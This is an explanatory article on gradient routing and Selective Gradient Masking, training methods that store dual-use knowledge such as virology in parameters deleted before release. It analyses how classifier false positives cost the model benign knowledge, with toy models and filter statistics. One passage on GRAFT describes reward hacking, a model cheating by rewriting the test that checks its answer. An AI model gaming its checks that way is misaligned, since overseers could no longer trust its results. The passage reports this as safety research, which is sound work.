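# The cost of misrouting benign learning into parameters that will be deleted

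## How knowledge is steered into parameters that are later deleted

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it predicts the next piece of a text. In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter, so knowledge of a subject spreads across the whole network. Since 2024, researchers have developed training methods that avoid this for a chosen subject, such as virology, called the target domain. They set aside a small part of the network (the removable parameters), train the model so that text about the target domain changes only that part, and delete those parameters before release. The rest of the network, the retained parameters, should then do well on everything except the target domain.

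The weak point is the labelling, because training sets are too large for people to read and the automatic classifier that decides which documents belong to the target domain makes mistakes. When it flags a harmless document, what the model learns from that document goes into the parameters that the developer will delete. Because of this misrouting, the deletion can also remove benign knowledge, meaning knowledge of anything outside the target domain.

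Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, and a developer can steer learning by changing what happens within that step. In the forward pass, the network reads a batch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how poor those predictions were. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Backpropagation then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which shows for each parameter how a small change would raise or lower the loss. Finally, in the update, the optimiser moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the developer sets a parameter's gradient to zero, that parameter stays essentially where it is and learns nothing from the batch.

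### Why delete parameters when one could filter the text

Some knowledge is dual-use. Virology, the example in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a deadly pathogen. Developers mostly deal with this by training models to refuse harmful requests and by screening requests and answers with classifiers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that these measures restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability intact, so an attacker who gets past them has all of it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can bring out harmful behaviour in these models by modifying the weights directly. Removing the knowledge from a finished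 model is also difficult. Unlearning methods, which try to do this, often damage other abilities, and further training on a few examples can quickly bring the knowledge back.

An alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored each document in a training set for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed documents that scored above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). A stricter threshold removes more dangerous text but also more useful text.

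Filtering has two drawbacks. It produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who also wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted biosecurity laboratory must train a second model. It also depends on the classifier catching nearly all the targeted documents, because the model learns from those it misses as it does from any others. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add that a model might learn enough to build a biological weapon from general biology texts, while a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless at biology. They proposed letting the model train on everything and controlling which parameters store what it learns.

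### Gradient routing and the three rules of SGTM

Gradient routing means multiplying gradients by weights that depend on the data, so that the developer decides which text updates which part of the network. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in October 2024. They treat the network as a graph of computations in which each value $v$ feeds into later values $u$, its children. For each data point $z_i$ the developer gives every connection a weight $\alpha$, and backpropagation becomes

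$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u\in \text{child}(v)}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

where $L$ is the loss and the tilde marks a routed gradient. If every $\alpha$ equals 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. The forward pass does not change, so the network can still use everything it knows to make a prediction.

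Expand, Route, Ablate is a procedure for language models that adds extra neurons to certain layers, routes learning about the target domain into them during training, and then deletes them. A short round of further training on benign text repaired some of the damage from the deletion. Other researchers have since extended the idea in several directions. For example, GRAM, a method by Roland and colleagues, gives each sensitive subject its own small removable module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes the largest uses so far, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

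Most of the evidence on misrouting comes from a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed with label errors in mind in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). A transformer language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, whose hidden units process each position separately. SGTM reserves some heads and hidden units in every block as removable parameters. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target domain, it reserved only one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block.

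The developer then sorts the training text into three groups, and SGTM has a rule for each.

| Group of text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged data: the classifier is confident that it is target domain | Whole network | Removable only |
| Unsorted data: no confident label | Whole network | All |
| Confirmed-benign data: the classifier is confident that it is benign | Removable parameters switched off | Retained only |

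On flagged data, SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the retained parameters to zero just before the update. The earlier variant from Cloud and colleagues instead zeroed the gradients of intermediate values in the network. This also stops those gradients from propagating further back, which distorts the learning of the parameters that are supposed to learn, and it still lets flagged text update some retained parameters.

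On confirmed-benign data, SGTM sets the removable parameters to zero during the forward pass. This trains the retained parameters to make predictions alone, as they must after the deletion. Unsorted data, which can be by far the largest group, gets ordinary training. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of the non-biology text to the unsorted group and only 10% to the confirmed-benign group, so most of the benign text in that run could update both parts of the network.

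In the last step, ablation, the developer sets all removable parameters to zero, which erases any useful knowledge they held along with the unwanted knowledge. Flagged text never updated the retained parameters, so a benign document flagged by mistake leaves no direct trace in the released model.

### Counting the classifier's mistakes

A classifier usually gives each document a score, and the developer flags everything above some threshold. This can produce false positives, which are benign documents that get flagged, and false negatives, which are target-domain documents left unflagged. The table shows an invented set of 100,000 documents, 4,000 of which belong to the target domain.

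| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target domain | 3,600 | 400 (false negatives) | 4,000 |
| Benign | 2,400 (false positives) | 93,600 | 96,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged text that belongs to the target domain, here 3,600 of 6,000, or 60%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate (the term Shilov and colleagues use), is the share of target-domain text that the classifier flags, here 3,600 of 4,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign text that the classifier flags, here 2,400 of 96,000, or 2.5%.

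In this example, the false-positive rate is only 2.5%, but 40% of the flagged text is benign because benign documents outnumber dangerous ones by 24 to 1. The false-positive rate measures how much of the benign text the developer misroutes. Precision measures how much of the flagged text, which trains the removable parameters, is dangerous. Lowering the threshold to catch more dangerous documents normally misroutes more benign ones too.

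Filtering discards the 2,400 false positives, whereas SGTM trains on them and puts the learning in parameters that will be ablated. A filtered model trains on the 400 false negatives as it would on any other text. Under SGTM, they would normally land in the unsorted group and update the whole network. However, once flagged text has made the removable parameters specialised, those parameters tend to take up learning from related unflagged text, an effect called absorption. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the specialised features already help to predict the related text, which leaves less error to push the rest of the network towards learning the same features.

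### Converting loss into compute

Researchers in this field mostly report losses, and a difference between two losses is hard to interpret. For example, Shilov and colleagues note that lowering a loss from 10 to 9, where the model is close to guessing, takes much less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. The same gap can therefore be a trivial setback or a serious one, depending on the subject and how good the model already is.

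Their solution is the compute penalty. They trained four ordinary models of different sizes on the unfiltered data and fitted a curve to the results, separately for each subject area:

$$\ell = a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that come from the fit. Reading the curve backwards gives the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach any given loss. The compute penalty is the percentage by which this falls short of the compute that the full baseline used:

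$$\text{penalty} = 1-\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{baseline}}}{\ell_{\text{method}}}\right)^{1/b}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the baseline reaches a loss of 3.00 on history articles, a model after ablation reaches 3.03, and $b$ is 0.1. Then (3.00 / 3.03) to the power of 10 is about 0.905, so an ordinary model could have matched the ablated one with 90.5% of the compute, and the penalty is 9.5%. If the losses were 6.00 and 6.03 on the same curve, the same gap of 0.03 would give a penalty of only 4.9%. A penalty of zero means no harm, and a negative penalty means the model did better than the baseline. Filtered models can do better on subjects far from the target domain because they spend the compute that the removed text would have used on other text.

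Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio, which expresses the same idea as a fraction. They record the loss of one baseline model throughout training, fit a curve to it, and find the point where the baseline's loss equaled that of the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it matches the baseline halfway through training. The ablated model in the example would have a ratio of about 0.905. The two papers' penalties and ratios are not strictly interchangeable, because Shilov and colleagues compare finished models of several sizes while Roland and colleagues follow a single size through training. Both measures describe how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for how well it would do a medical or scientific task.

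### Three different costs

A compute penalty on benign text shows that a model has lost something, but not why. The loss has three possible causes, which need different remedies.

When the classifier flags benign documents by mistake, the model loses whatever it would have learned from them and did not pick up elsewhere. In the invented example, there are 2,400 such documents. How much knowledge is lost this way depends on the false-positive rate and on which documents the classifier gets wrong. Perfect labels would prevent this loss.

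Even a perfect classifier would put at risk benign knowledge that is close to the target domain. A paper on how a virus enters a cell also teaches something about cells, immunity and medicine. The classifier would correctly flag that paper, and the retained parameters would then miss the medicine along with the virology. Filtering the paper out of the training data has the same drawback. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that gradient routing could plausibly make this tradeoff less severe. Roland and colleagues say that where the overlap is large, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

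The remaining penalty is a fixed one from the training method itself, which occurs even with perfect labels and on subjects unrelated to the target domain. It may arise partly because text about biology also contains ordinary grammar and general facts, which SGTM prevents the retained parameters from learning from flagged documents. The released network is also slightly smaller than the one trained, which may add to the penalty. For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues put the penalty on general knowledge at 5% in some passages and 6% in others, and attribute it to gradient masking. But their labels in that experiment came from an imperfect classifier, so some of the penalty may be due to false flags. Isolating the fixed penalty would require training with perfect labels and testing on subjects far from the target domain, while isolating the effect of false flags would require raising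 the false-positive rate and keeping everything else the same.

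## What happens to benign text that is flagged by mistake

Suppose a developer wants to remove virology knowledge from a model, and the training set contains a leaflet for parents about childhood vaccination. The leaflet explains that a sore arm and a mild fever are common after the injection and usually pass within two days. Because it also mentions viruses, doses and antibodies, the classifier flags it. SGTM then handles the leaflet the same way it handles a paper on viral genetics.

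### The path of one leaflet

In the forward pass, the whole network processes "usually pass within two" to predict the next word, "days". If it gives "days" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The retained parameters probably hold most of the relevant knowledge of English and medicine, but training on this error updates only the removable ones.

Based on the layer sizes that Shilov and colleagues list, about 4.2 million of the Wikipedia model's 254 million parameters (1.7%) are removable. Nearly everything the model learns from the leaflet goes into them. Training looks normal, because the whole network gets slightly better at predicting similar text and the training loss falls as usual. The damage appears only when the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

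The leaflet does leave one small trace in the released model, in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between other layers. Shilov and colleagues treat the trainable settings in these layers as joint parameters, meaning that all text updates them and the ablation leaves them in place. These settings are too few to store much about fevers.

The earlier language-model experiments by Cloud and colleagues routed single tokens instead of whole documents. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "antibodies", "cell" and "vaccine", and routed the learning from those tokens regardless of context. This rule affects the leaflet even without a false flag. The model learns to predict "vaccine" mostly in the removable neurons and learns the rest of the leaflet normally.

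A smaller model in the same paper used graded weights. Its target domain was children's stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. Each token in those stories got a weight between 0 (full routing) and 1 (ordinary training), with lower weights for tokens that were more common there than in other stories. "Tree" got 0 and "mom" got 0.993. "Bird", which was about four times as frequent in the forest stories, got 0.585, so some of what the model learned about birds went into neurons that the researchers later deleted. Grading limits misrouting to the words most typical of the target domain, whereas SGTM misroutes every sentence of a falsely flagged document.

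### Three ways to lose benign knowledge

The most obvious loss is that the leaflet doesn't update the retained parameters, just as it wouldn't if a filter had removed it. How much this matters depends on the rest of the training text. If a thousand unflagged pages also explain that the fever passes, one missing leaflet makes almost no difference.

GRAM reduces this loss by updating the retained parameters, as well as the removable module, on a random share of flagged batches. Roland and colleagues use 30% in their experiments with children's stories and 50% in those with virology and other dual-use subjects. The remaining flagged batches update only the removable module. Benign text flagged by mistake therefore has a fair chance of updating the retained parameters, but so does dangerous text.

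The second loss is less visible because it affects documents that the classifier handled correctly. Once the removable parameters have learned from flagged leaflets, they also help to predict unflagged ones, most of which are in the unsorted group. This reduces the network's error on the unflagged leaflets, so the retained parameters get a weaker error signal and learn less from them than they would have if the flagged leaflets had never existed. Filtering cannot cause this loss, because no parameters learn from a discarded document.

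The same absorption makes SGTM useful when the classifier misses dangerous text. It depends on the two parts making predictions together. Cloud and colleagues contrast gradient routing with DEMix, an older design in which each subject has its own expert and only one expert processes a given text. A feature in one DEMix expert doesn't stop another from learning the same feature, because the second expert has no access to the first. DEMix therefore avoids the weaker error signal, but it also fails to contain dangerous text that the labels missed.

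*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* distinguishes two effects. In the first, which it calls inoculation, the removable part already predicts the text well, so the error and every resulting update are small. It uses "absorption" only for the second, in which the removable part takes a larger share of each update because it already contains relevant features. Either could cause benign learning to be lost. The evidence for absorption is weak, because in exploratory experiments the gradients did not separate between the two parts as strongly as Shilov and colleagues had reported. Roland and colleagues also say they have not tested the absorption account directly. There are therefore good reasons to expect a weaker error signal, but we can't infer from the mechanism alone how much weaker it would be.

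The third loss happens at ablation. Later layers of a network take the output of earlier ones as input, so retained layers adjust to the removable parameters' usual output. If the removable units add 2 to an internal signal on nearly all text, for example, a later retained layer may learn to subtract 2. Deleting the units then leaves the signal wrong by 2 on all that text, even if they held no knowledge worth keeping. False flags probably make this worse, because removable units that train only on virology can stay inactive on other text, while units that also train on leaflets, recipes and news become active on much more of it.

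The clearest example comes from the 0.7-billion-parameter model, where Cloud and colleagues deleted 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Loss rose by 1.94 on general educational web text, compared with 1.69 on text about hazardous biology. Most of the web text had nothing to do with viruses, so missing virology knowledge cannot explain the increase there, and a short round of further training undid nearly all of it. In the smaller story model, the researchers also trained a control with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting the neurons from the control had a negligible effect, which shows that routing made the original network depend on them.

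Cloud and colleagues also worried about an "internal tug of war". In the story model, the weight for fully routed tokens in the original neurons was −0.75, so flagged text pushed those neurons to predict the tokens worse while the added neurons learned to predict them better. If benign text was flagged by mistake, the retained part would lose knowledge it already had. Preliminary measurements suggest that the tug of war was not the main cause of the rise in loss. Compared with a model trained on filtered data, the ablated model was worse on unrouted tokens and better on routed ones, the opposite of what a tug of war would produce.

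SGTM guards against the disturbance by training on confirmed-benign data with the removable parameters switched off. Shilov and colleagues also calibrate their models after ablation, before measuring the main losses. They train one correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so that a token with an extremely low probability does not dominate the result. Their published losses on benign text therefore leave out some of the crudest damage from ablation.

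### A toy model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the missing update and the weaker error signal combine. It is an invented illustration and comes from none of the papers. Let the network have two weights, a retained weight $a$ and a removable weight $b$, both starting at 0. It has one benign fact to learn, such as how long the fever lasts. Its prediction is $a+b$, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is

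$$L=\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2$$

The negative gradient is the same for both weights, $-\partial L/\partial a=-\partial L/\partial b=1-a-b$. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the remaining error, no matter which weight reduced the error earlier.

Of all the text that teaches this fact, let a share $q$ be flagged by mistake, a share $u$ be unsorted, and a share $r$ be confirmed benign. Flagged text updates $b$ only. Unsorted text updates both weights. Confirmed-benign text updates $a$ with $b$ switched off, so the error there is $1-a$. With a learning rate of 1, and with many small steps treated as continuous time, the weights change as follows:

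$$\frac{da}{dt}=u(1-a-b)+r(1-a),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=(u+q)(1-a-b)$$

Filtering, by comparison, discards the flagged share and has no removable weight, so $da/dt=(u+r)(1-a)$, and $a$ reaches 1 as long as some unflagged text teaches the fact.

Start with no confirmed-benign text: $q=0.1$, $u=0.9$ and $r=0$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $da/db=u/(u+q)$, so $a$ is always 0.9 times $b$. Learning stops when the two add up to 1, which gives

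$$a=\frac{u}{2u+q}=\frac{0.9}{1.9}\approx0.47$$

Before ablation the network makes no errors. Afterwards it predicts 0.47 where the answer is 1, so it has lost more than half of what it learned, although the classifier flagged only a tenth of the text. The false flags account for only 0.03 of this drop. With $q=0$ and $u=1$, the formula still gives 0.50, because unsorted text trains both weights equally and half of the learning goes into $b$.

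The order of the text can make the flags far more harmful. If all the flagged text came first and training on it continued until the error vanished, $b$ would reach 1. The unsorted text would then produce no error, and $a$ would stay at 0 even though 90% of the text could have trained it. This is an extreme case, since training sets are normally shuffled, but it isolates the effect of the weaker error signal.

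Now let a tenth of the text be confirmed benign, so that $q=0.1$, $u=0.8$ and $r=0.1$. Write $x=1-a$ for the part of the answer that would be missing after ablation. The equations become

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-0.9x+0.8b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=0.9x-0.9b$$

The solutions are sums of decaying exponentials whose rates $\lambda$ satisfy $(0.9-\lambda)^2=0.8\times0.9$. The two rates are about 1.75 and 0.05, and with both weights starting at 0 the result is

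$$a(t)\approx1-\tfrac12e^{-1.75t}-\tfrac12e^{-0.05t}$$

The fast term brings $a$ to about one half almost at once, and the slow term then brings it to 1.

| Time | Retained weight $a$ | Removable weight $b$ | $a$ under filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The second stage is slow because the combined prediction is already right. A confirmed-benign document raises $a$, which pushes $a+b$ slightly above 1. The other documents then pull both weights back down, which cancels nearly half of the gain in $a$. The net effect is a transfer from $b$ to $a$, at roughly half the rate at which confirmed-benign text alone would train $a$. $a$ needs about 31 units of time to reach 0.9, compared with 2.6 under filtering, so a model that stops training early keeps only part of what it could have kept.

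Finally, suppose the classifier flags every text that teaches the fact, perhaps because it reacts to the word "vaccination". Then $u$ and $r$ are both 0, so $da/dt=0$ and $a$ stays at 0 while $b$ rises to 1. Ablation removes the fact completely, as filtering would have. Confirmed-benign text on other subjects cannot help, since it does not contain the fact. Mistakes scattered at random over many subjects are therefore much less harmful than the same number of mistakes concentrated on one. If flagged text also updated $a$ half the time, as in GRAM's dual-use experiments, $a$ would end at one third.

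### How far to trust the toy model

The assumption that both weights learn equally fast is wrong for SGTM. If each weight stands for a group of parameters that all contribute to the answer, the larger group moves the prediction more at every step. Let $b$ learn at a fraction $s$ of the speed of $a$. With no confirmed-benign text, the retained weight then ends at

$$a=\frac{u}{u+s(u+q)}$$

For $s=0.02$, close to the relative size of the removable part in the Wikipedia model, this is about 0.98 instead of 0.47. This is consistent with the control model of Cloud and colleagues, in which a small set of extra neurons trained without routing learned so little that deleting them hardly mattered. Shilov and colleagues likewise found that benign text mainly updates the retained parameters. However, a removable part that has specialised and already has features for vaccines may take more of the learning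 from a leaflet than its size suggests. No such correction helps when the classifier flags every text that teaches a fact, because the retained weight gets no updates.

Equal speeds are more realistic for GRAFT, the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which adds a retained and a removable adapter of identical size to a finished model. GRAFT is meant to remove reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its answer. The paper describes a case with the same arithmetic as the toy model, in which both adapters are simply matrices added to the same weight matrix and so get identical gradients on every unflagged sample. LoRA adapters, a common type, approximate this case and separated behaviours less well in the paper's experiments. GRAFT instead uses adapters with their own hidden units.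 It also doubles the removable adapter's gradient on flagged samples, which in the toy model would lower the result from 0.47 to 0.45.

The GRAFT experiments include a rough test of what happens when $r$ is zero. The method normally includes anchor updates, which train only the retained adapter on some samples. Without them, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments and below that of the untrained model in another. But in an arithmetic task with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving them out made no significant difference (77.8% against 79.2%). The paper suggests that the removable adapter may sometimes learn representations that the intended task needs, which ablation then deletes. It also suggests that poor results may occur because a model that cheats on every attempt never produces an honest solution to learn from. The failures are consistent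 with the toy model but do not confirm it.

GRAM keeps its modules switched off for most of the training on benign text. In the dual-use experiments, Roland and colleagues switched on one of the four modules, chosen at random, in only 20% of the benign batches. Each module was therefore active in about 5% of them, which limited how much benign learning could end up in it. That protection depends on labels. When the researchers hid half of the labels, every module took part in the unlabelled batches, as in SGTM.

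The toy model only adds its weights together, so it cannot show the disturbance at ablation, which occurs when later layers process the deleted output. It also uses plain gradient descent, while these language models use variants of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a parameter that often gets a zero gradient may take larger steps at other times. These larger steps can restore the parameter's pace of learning, but they don't recover the content of a leaflet it never learned from.

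### Masking parameters or masking activations

How much of the leaflet reaches the released model also depends on where in the network the method blocks the gradient. The difference between SGTM, which masks the gradients of parameters, and the 2024 variant, which masks those of intermediate values (activations), is easiest to see in one MLP layer. Its hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$ (part of the up-projection) and outgoing weights $v_j$ (part of the down-projection). For an input $x$, the unit and the layer compute

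$$h_j=\phi(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad y=\sum_j h_j v_j+b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the $b$ terms are biases. Let $g=\partial L/\partial y$ be the gradient that arrives from the layers above. Backpropagation then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=h_j\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}=g\cdot v_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\,\phi'_j\,x$$

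with $\phi'_j$ the slope of $\phi$ at that unit. SGTM calculates all of these and then discards the results for $w_j$, $v_j$ and the biases of the retained units. The gradient that travels further down the network is complete.

The 2024 variant sets $\partial L/\partial h_j$ to zero for the retained units. This stops the update to $w_j$ but has two side effects. The formula for $v_j$ does not contain $\partial L/\partial h_j$, so flagged text still updates the outgoing weights of retained units. Earlier layers also receive a gradient that lacks the contribution of every retained unit.

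The same applies to attention heads, where the output projection corresponds to the down-projection. The table below shows which weights a falsely flagged leaflet updates.

| Weights | SGTM | 2024 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Removable heads and hidden units | Yes | Yes |
| Incoming weights of retained units, in masked layers | No | No |
| Outgoing weights of retained units (down-projections) | No | Yes |
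| Output biases | No | Yes |
| Layers that the developer leaves unmasked | None by default | Yes |
| Token embeddings | No by default | Yes |
| Normalisation layers | Yes | Yes |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input. Shilov and colleagues normally treat them as retained parameters. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, however, they let text in both languages update the embeddings, because Spanish has many tokens that never occur in English. A misrouted English story would therefore still have improved the representation of its words in the released model.

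The 2024 variant did much worse than SGTM on benign text, even though the table shows that more of a misrouted leaflet survives its ablation. Shilov and colleagues trained models with both methods on Wikipedia, using the same number of removable heads and hidden units. By the end of training, the 2024 variant's loss on both benign text and biology was roughly what a model trained without the biology articles had reached after 20% of its training. In the bilingual experiment, SGTM also had the lower loss on English, however much of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

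The size of the gap may depend partly on the settings used. Cloud and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to which layers it masks and how strongly, and settings that suit SGTM may not suit the older variant. The final losses also do not show how much of the damage arose during training and how much at ablation.

Another variant in the same comparison masks parameter gradients, as SGTM does, but lets flagged text update the down-projections and output biases. Flagged text can therefore update many of the same weights as in the 2024 variant, but backpropagation stays intact. This variant's final loss was lower than SGTM's on general text and on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although it gave a worse balance between removing biology and keeping the rest. Letting flagged text update those weights thus seems to have helped benign knowledge, so distorted gradients are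 the more likely reason for the 2024 variant's poor result.

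## How much benign text classifiers flag, and what it costs to filter it out

How much benign text a developer could misroute depends on how often classifiers flag it by mistake. Most of the evidence comes from work on filtering, which uses the same kind of classifier. Filtering is also the baseline for judging misrouting, which adds to the harm from the classifier's mistakes only if the routed model loses more benign knowledge than a model trained on text filtered with the same labels.

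### A precision figure that belongs to a keyword list

Shilov and colleagues illustrate the problem with the hazardous-biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, which they describe as a classifier that has only 44% precision at 98% recall and removes over 8% of the training data. All three numbers appear in the original paper, but they describe only the first of the filter's two stages, and the precision was measured on a test set very different from a training corpus.

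The first stage checks each document for 6,178 keywords, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers in the target domain. Any document with at least two keywords goes to the second stage, a small language model trained to recognise target-domain text. In their strongest filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the first, 8.42% of all documents.

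The keyword list's precision was 44% on a test set of 30,330 labelled documents. Of these, 36% belonged to the target domain, a far larger share than in a web corpus. The test set also included 6,637 benign web pages, selected because the keyword list had flagged them. Without those pages, the same list's precision was 58%, so the difference came entirely from the test set.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard, but their data allow an estimate. To help train the second stage, they had the language model Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. It placed 8,538 of them, or 11.4%, in the target domain. They told it to count borderline texts as part of that domain, so the true share may be lower. If these documents are typical, nearly nine in ten of the web documents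 the list flagged were benign.

### The arithmetic for a trillion tokens

Let $\pi$ be the share of all text that belongs to the target domain, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. The flagged share $f$ and the precision $P$ are then

$$f=\pi R+(1-\pi)F,\qquad P=\frac{\pi R}{f}$$

Anyone who knows $f$, $P$ and $R$ can work backwards to the other two:

$$\pi=\frac{fP}{R},\qquad F=\frac{f(1-P)}{1-\pi}$$

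The table applies these formulas to a training set of 1,000 billion tokens. The keyword list flags 80 billion of them and has a recall of 98%. The first column of numbers uses the precision from the test set, and the second uses the precision estimated from the flagged web pages.

| | Precision 44% | Precision 11.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged text in the target domain | 35 billion | 9 billion |
| Flagged text that is benign | 45 billion | 71 billion |
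| Target domain as a share of all text | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate | 4.6% | 7.2% |

The second estimate is better because it comes from the kind of text that the developers filtered. It is still rough. The 8.42% is a share of documents, and the share of tokens is probably higher, since a long document has more chances to contain two keywords. The recall also comes from the test set, but this hardly matters, because with a recall of 80% the false-positive rate would still be 7.2%.

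One other result fits the lower prevalence estimate of 0.9%. O'Brien and colleagues removed 0.94% of the main training documents when they used both stages and flagged only documents that the second stage scored as more likely than not to be target domain. This is not independent evidence, because the second stage was trained partly on the same Llama labels.

An estimated 0.9% of all text is in the target domain, so each percentage point of false positives flags about 10 billion benign tokens, more than the whole target domain contains. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the keyword list would have a precision of 60% if a tenth of all text were in the target domain, and 1.3% if a thousandth were. To reach 90% precision at the estimated prevalence, it could flag only about 1 billion benign tokens, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

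### What the filtered models lost

At a precision of 11.4%, the keyword list would have removed about 31 million benign documents from the 410 million in the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. Training had a main stage of 500 billion tokens and a final stage of 50 billion that included more scientific text and exercises. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four benign benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

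| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Both stages | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Keywords | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

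The strongest filter lowered the average score by half a point and the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Some of the variation is surely noise. LAMBADA scores differ by seven points between models, and it's hard to see why removing virology text would help a model guess the last word of a story. Without LAMBADA, the averages of all five models lie within one point of each other.

The comparison between the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of false positives. The two models had the same main stage, but in the final stage of the third-row model, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps with documents that the keyword list had flagged and the second classifier had cleared. Its MMLU score was 1.6 points higher. The two models that used both filter stages in the main stage differ in the same direction, by 0.75 points. This suggests that wrongly flagged scientific text helps a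 model, but four training runs are too few to estimate how much.

The small losses do not prove that false positives do little harm, for two reasons. First, every filtered model still trained on 550 billion tokens, because O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with other text and a little repetition. The results therefore show the effect of replacing flagged text with unflagged text. SGTM uses training steps on flagged text, so a developer would have to train for longer to compensate in the same way. Second, the benchmarks mostly test subjects far from hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net loss of ability outside biology, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

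### Which benign documents get flagged

In the toy model, mistakes did the most harm when concentrated on one subject, and real classifiers tend to concentrate theirs on text that resembles the target domain. Excluding web pages, the test set used by O'Brien and colleagues had 12,884 benign documents, mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them. The published precision and recall imply that the keyword list flagged about 6,860 of these, or 53%, compared with an estimated 7.2% of web text as a whole.

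Much of this comes from how they built the list. They kept a keyword if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers were in target-domain papers, so up to 60% could be in benign ones. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "immunosuppressive therapies", "inactivated vaccine" and "vertebrate cells". Two such terms are enough to flag a paper on kidney transplants.

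The second stage reduces these errors without eliminating them. O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that their two-stage filter had removed from the final training stage. Among them were:

- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
- a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about how to protect .NET code from reverse engineering
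- a set of English–French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring.

Non-technical writing about COVID was a common source of mistakes, partly because of deliberate choices. O'Brien and colleagues instructed Llama to favour the target-domain label for technical text about COVID, and they trained the second stage on those labels. They also set the second stage's threshold very low, at a score of 0.0105 out of 1, because they preferred too much filtering to too little. They acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

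Other documents in the sample are harder to judge. One describes how immune cells attack transplanted airways in mice, and another discusses how chemists might modify amoxicillin to overcome resistant bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues think texts on drugs and antimicrobial resistance probably fall within the target domain. A developer with a narrower boundary would call the same removals false positives. Shilov and colleagues use a broader boundary in their strict Wikipedia filter, which removes medicine and chemistry on purpose.

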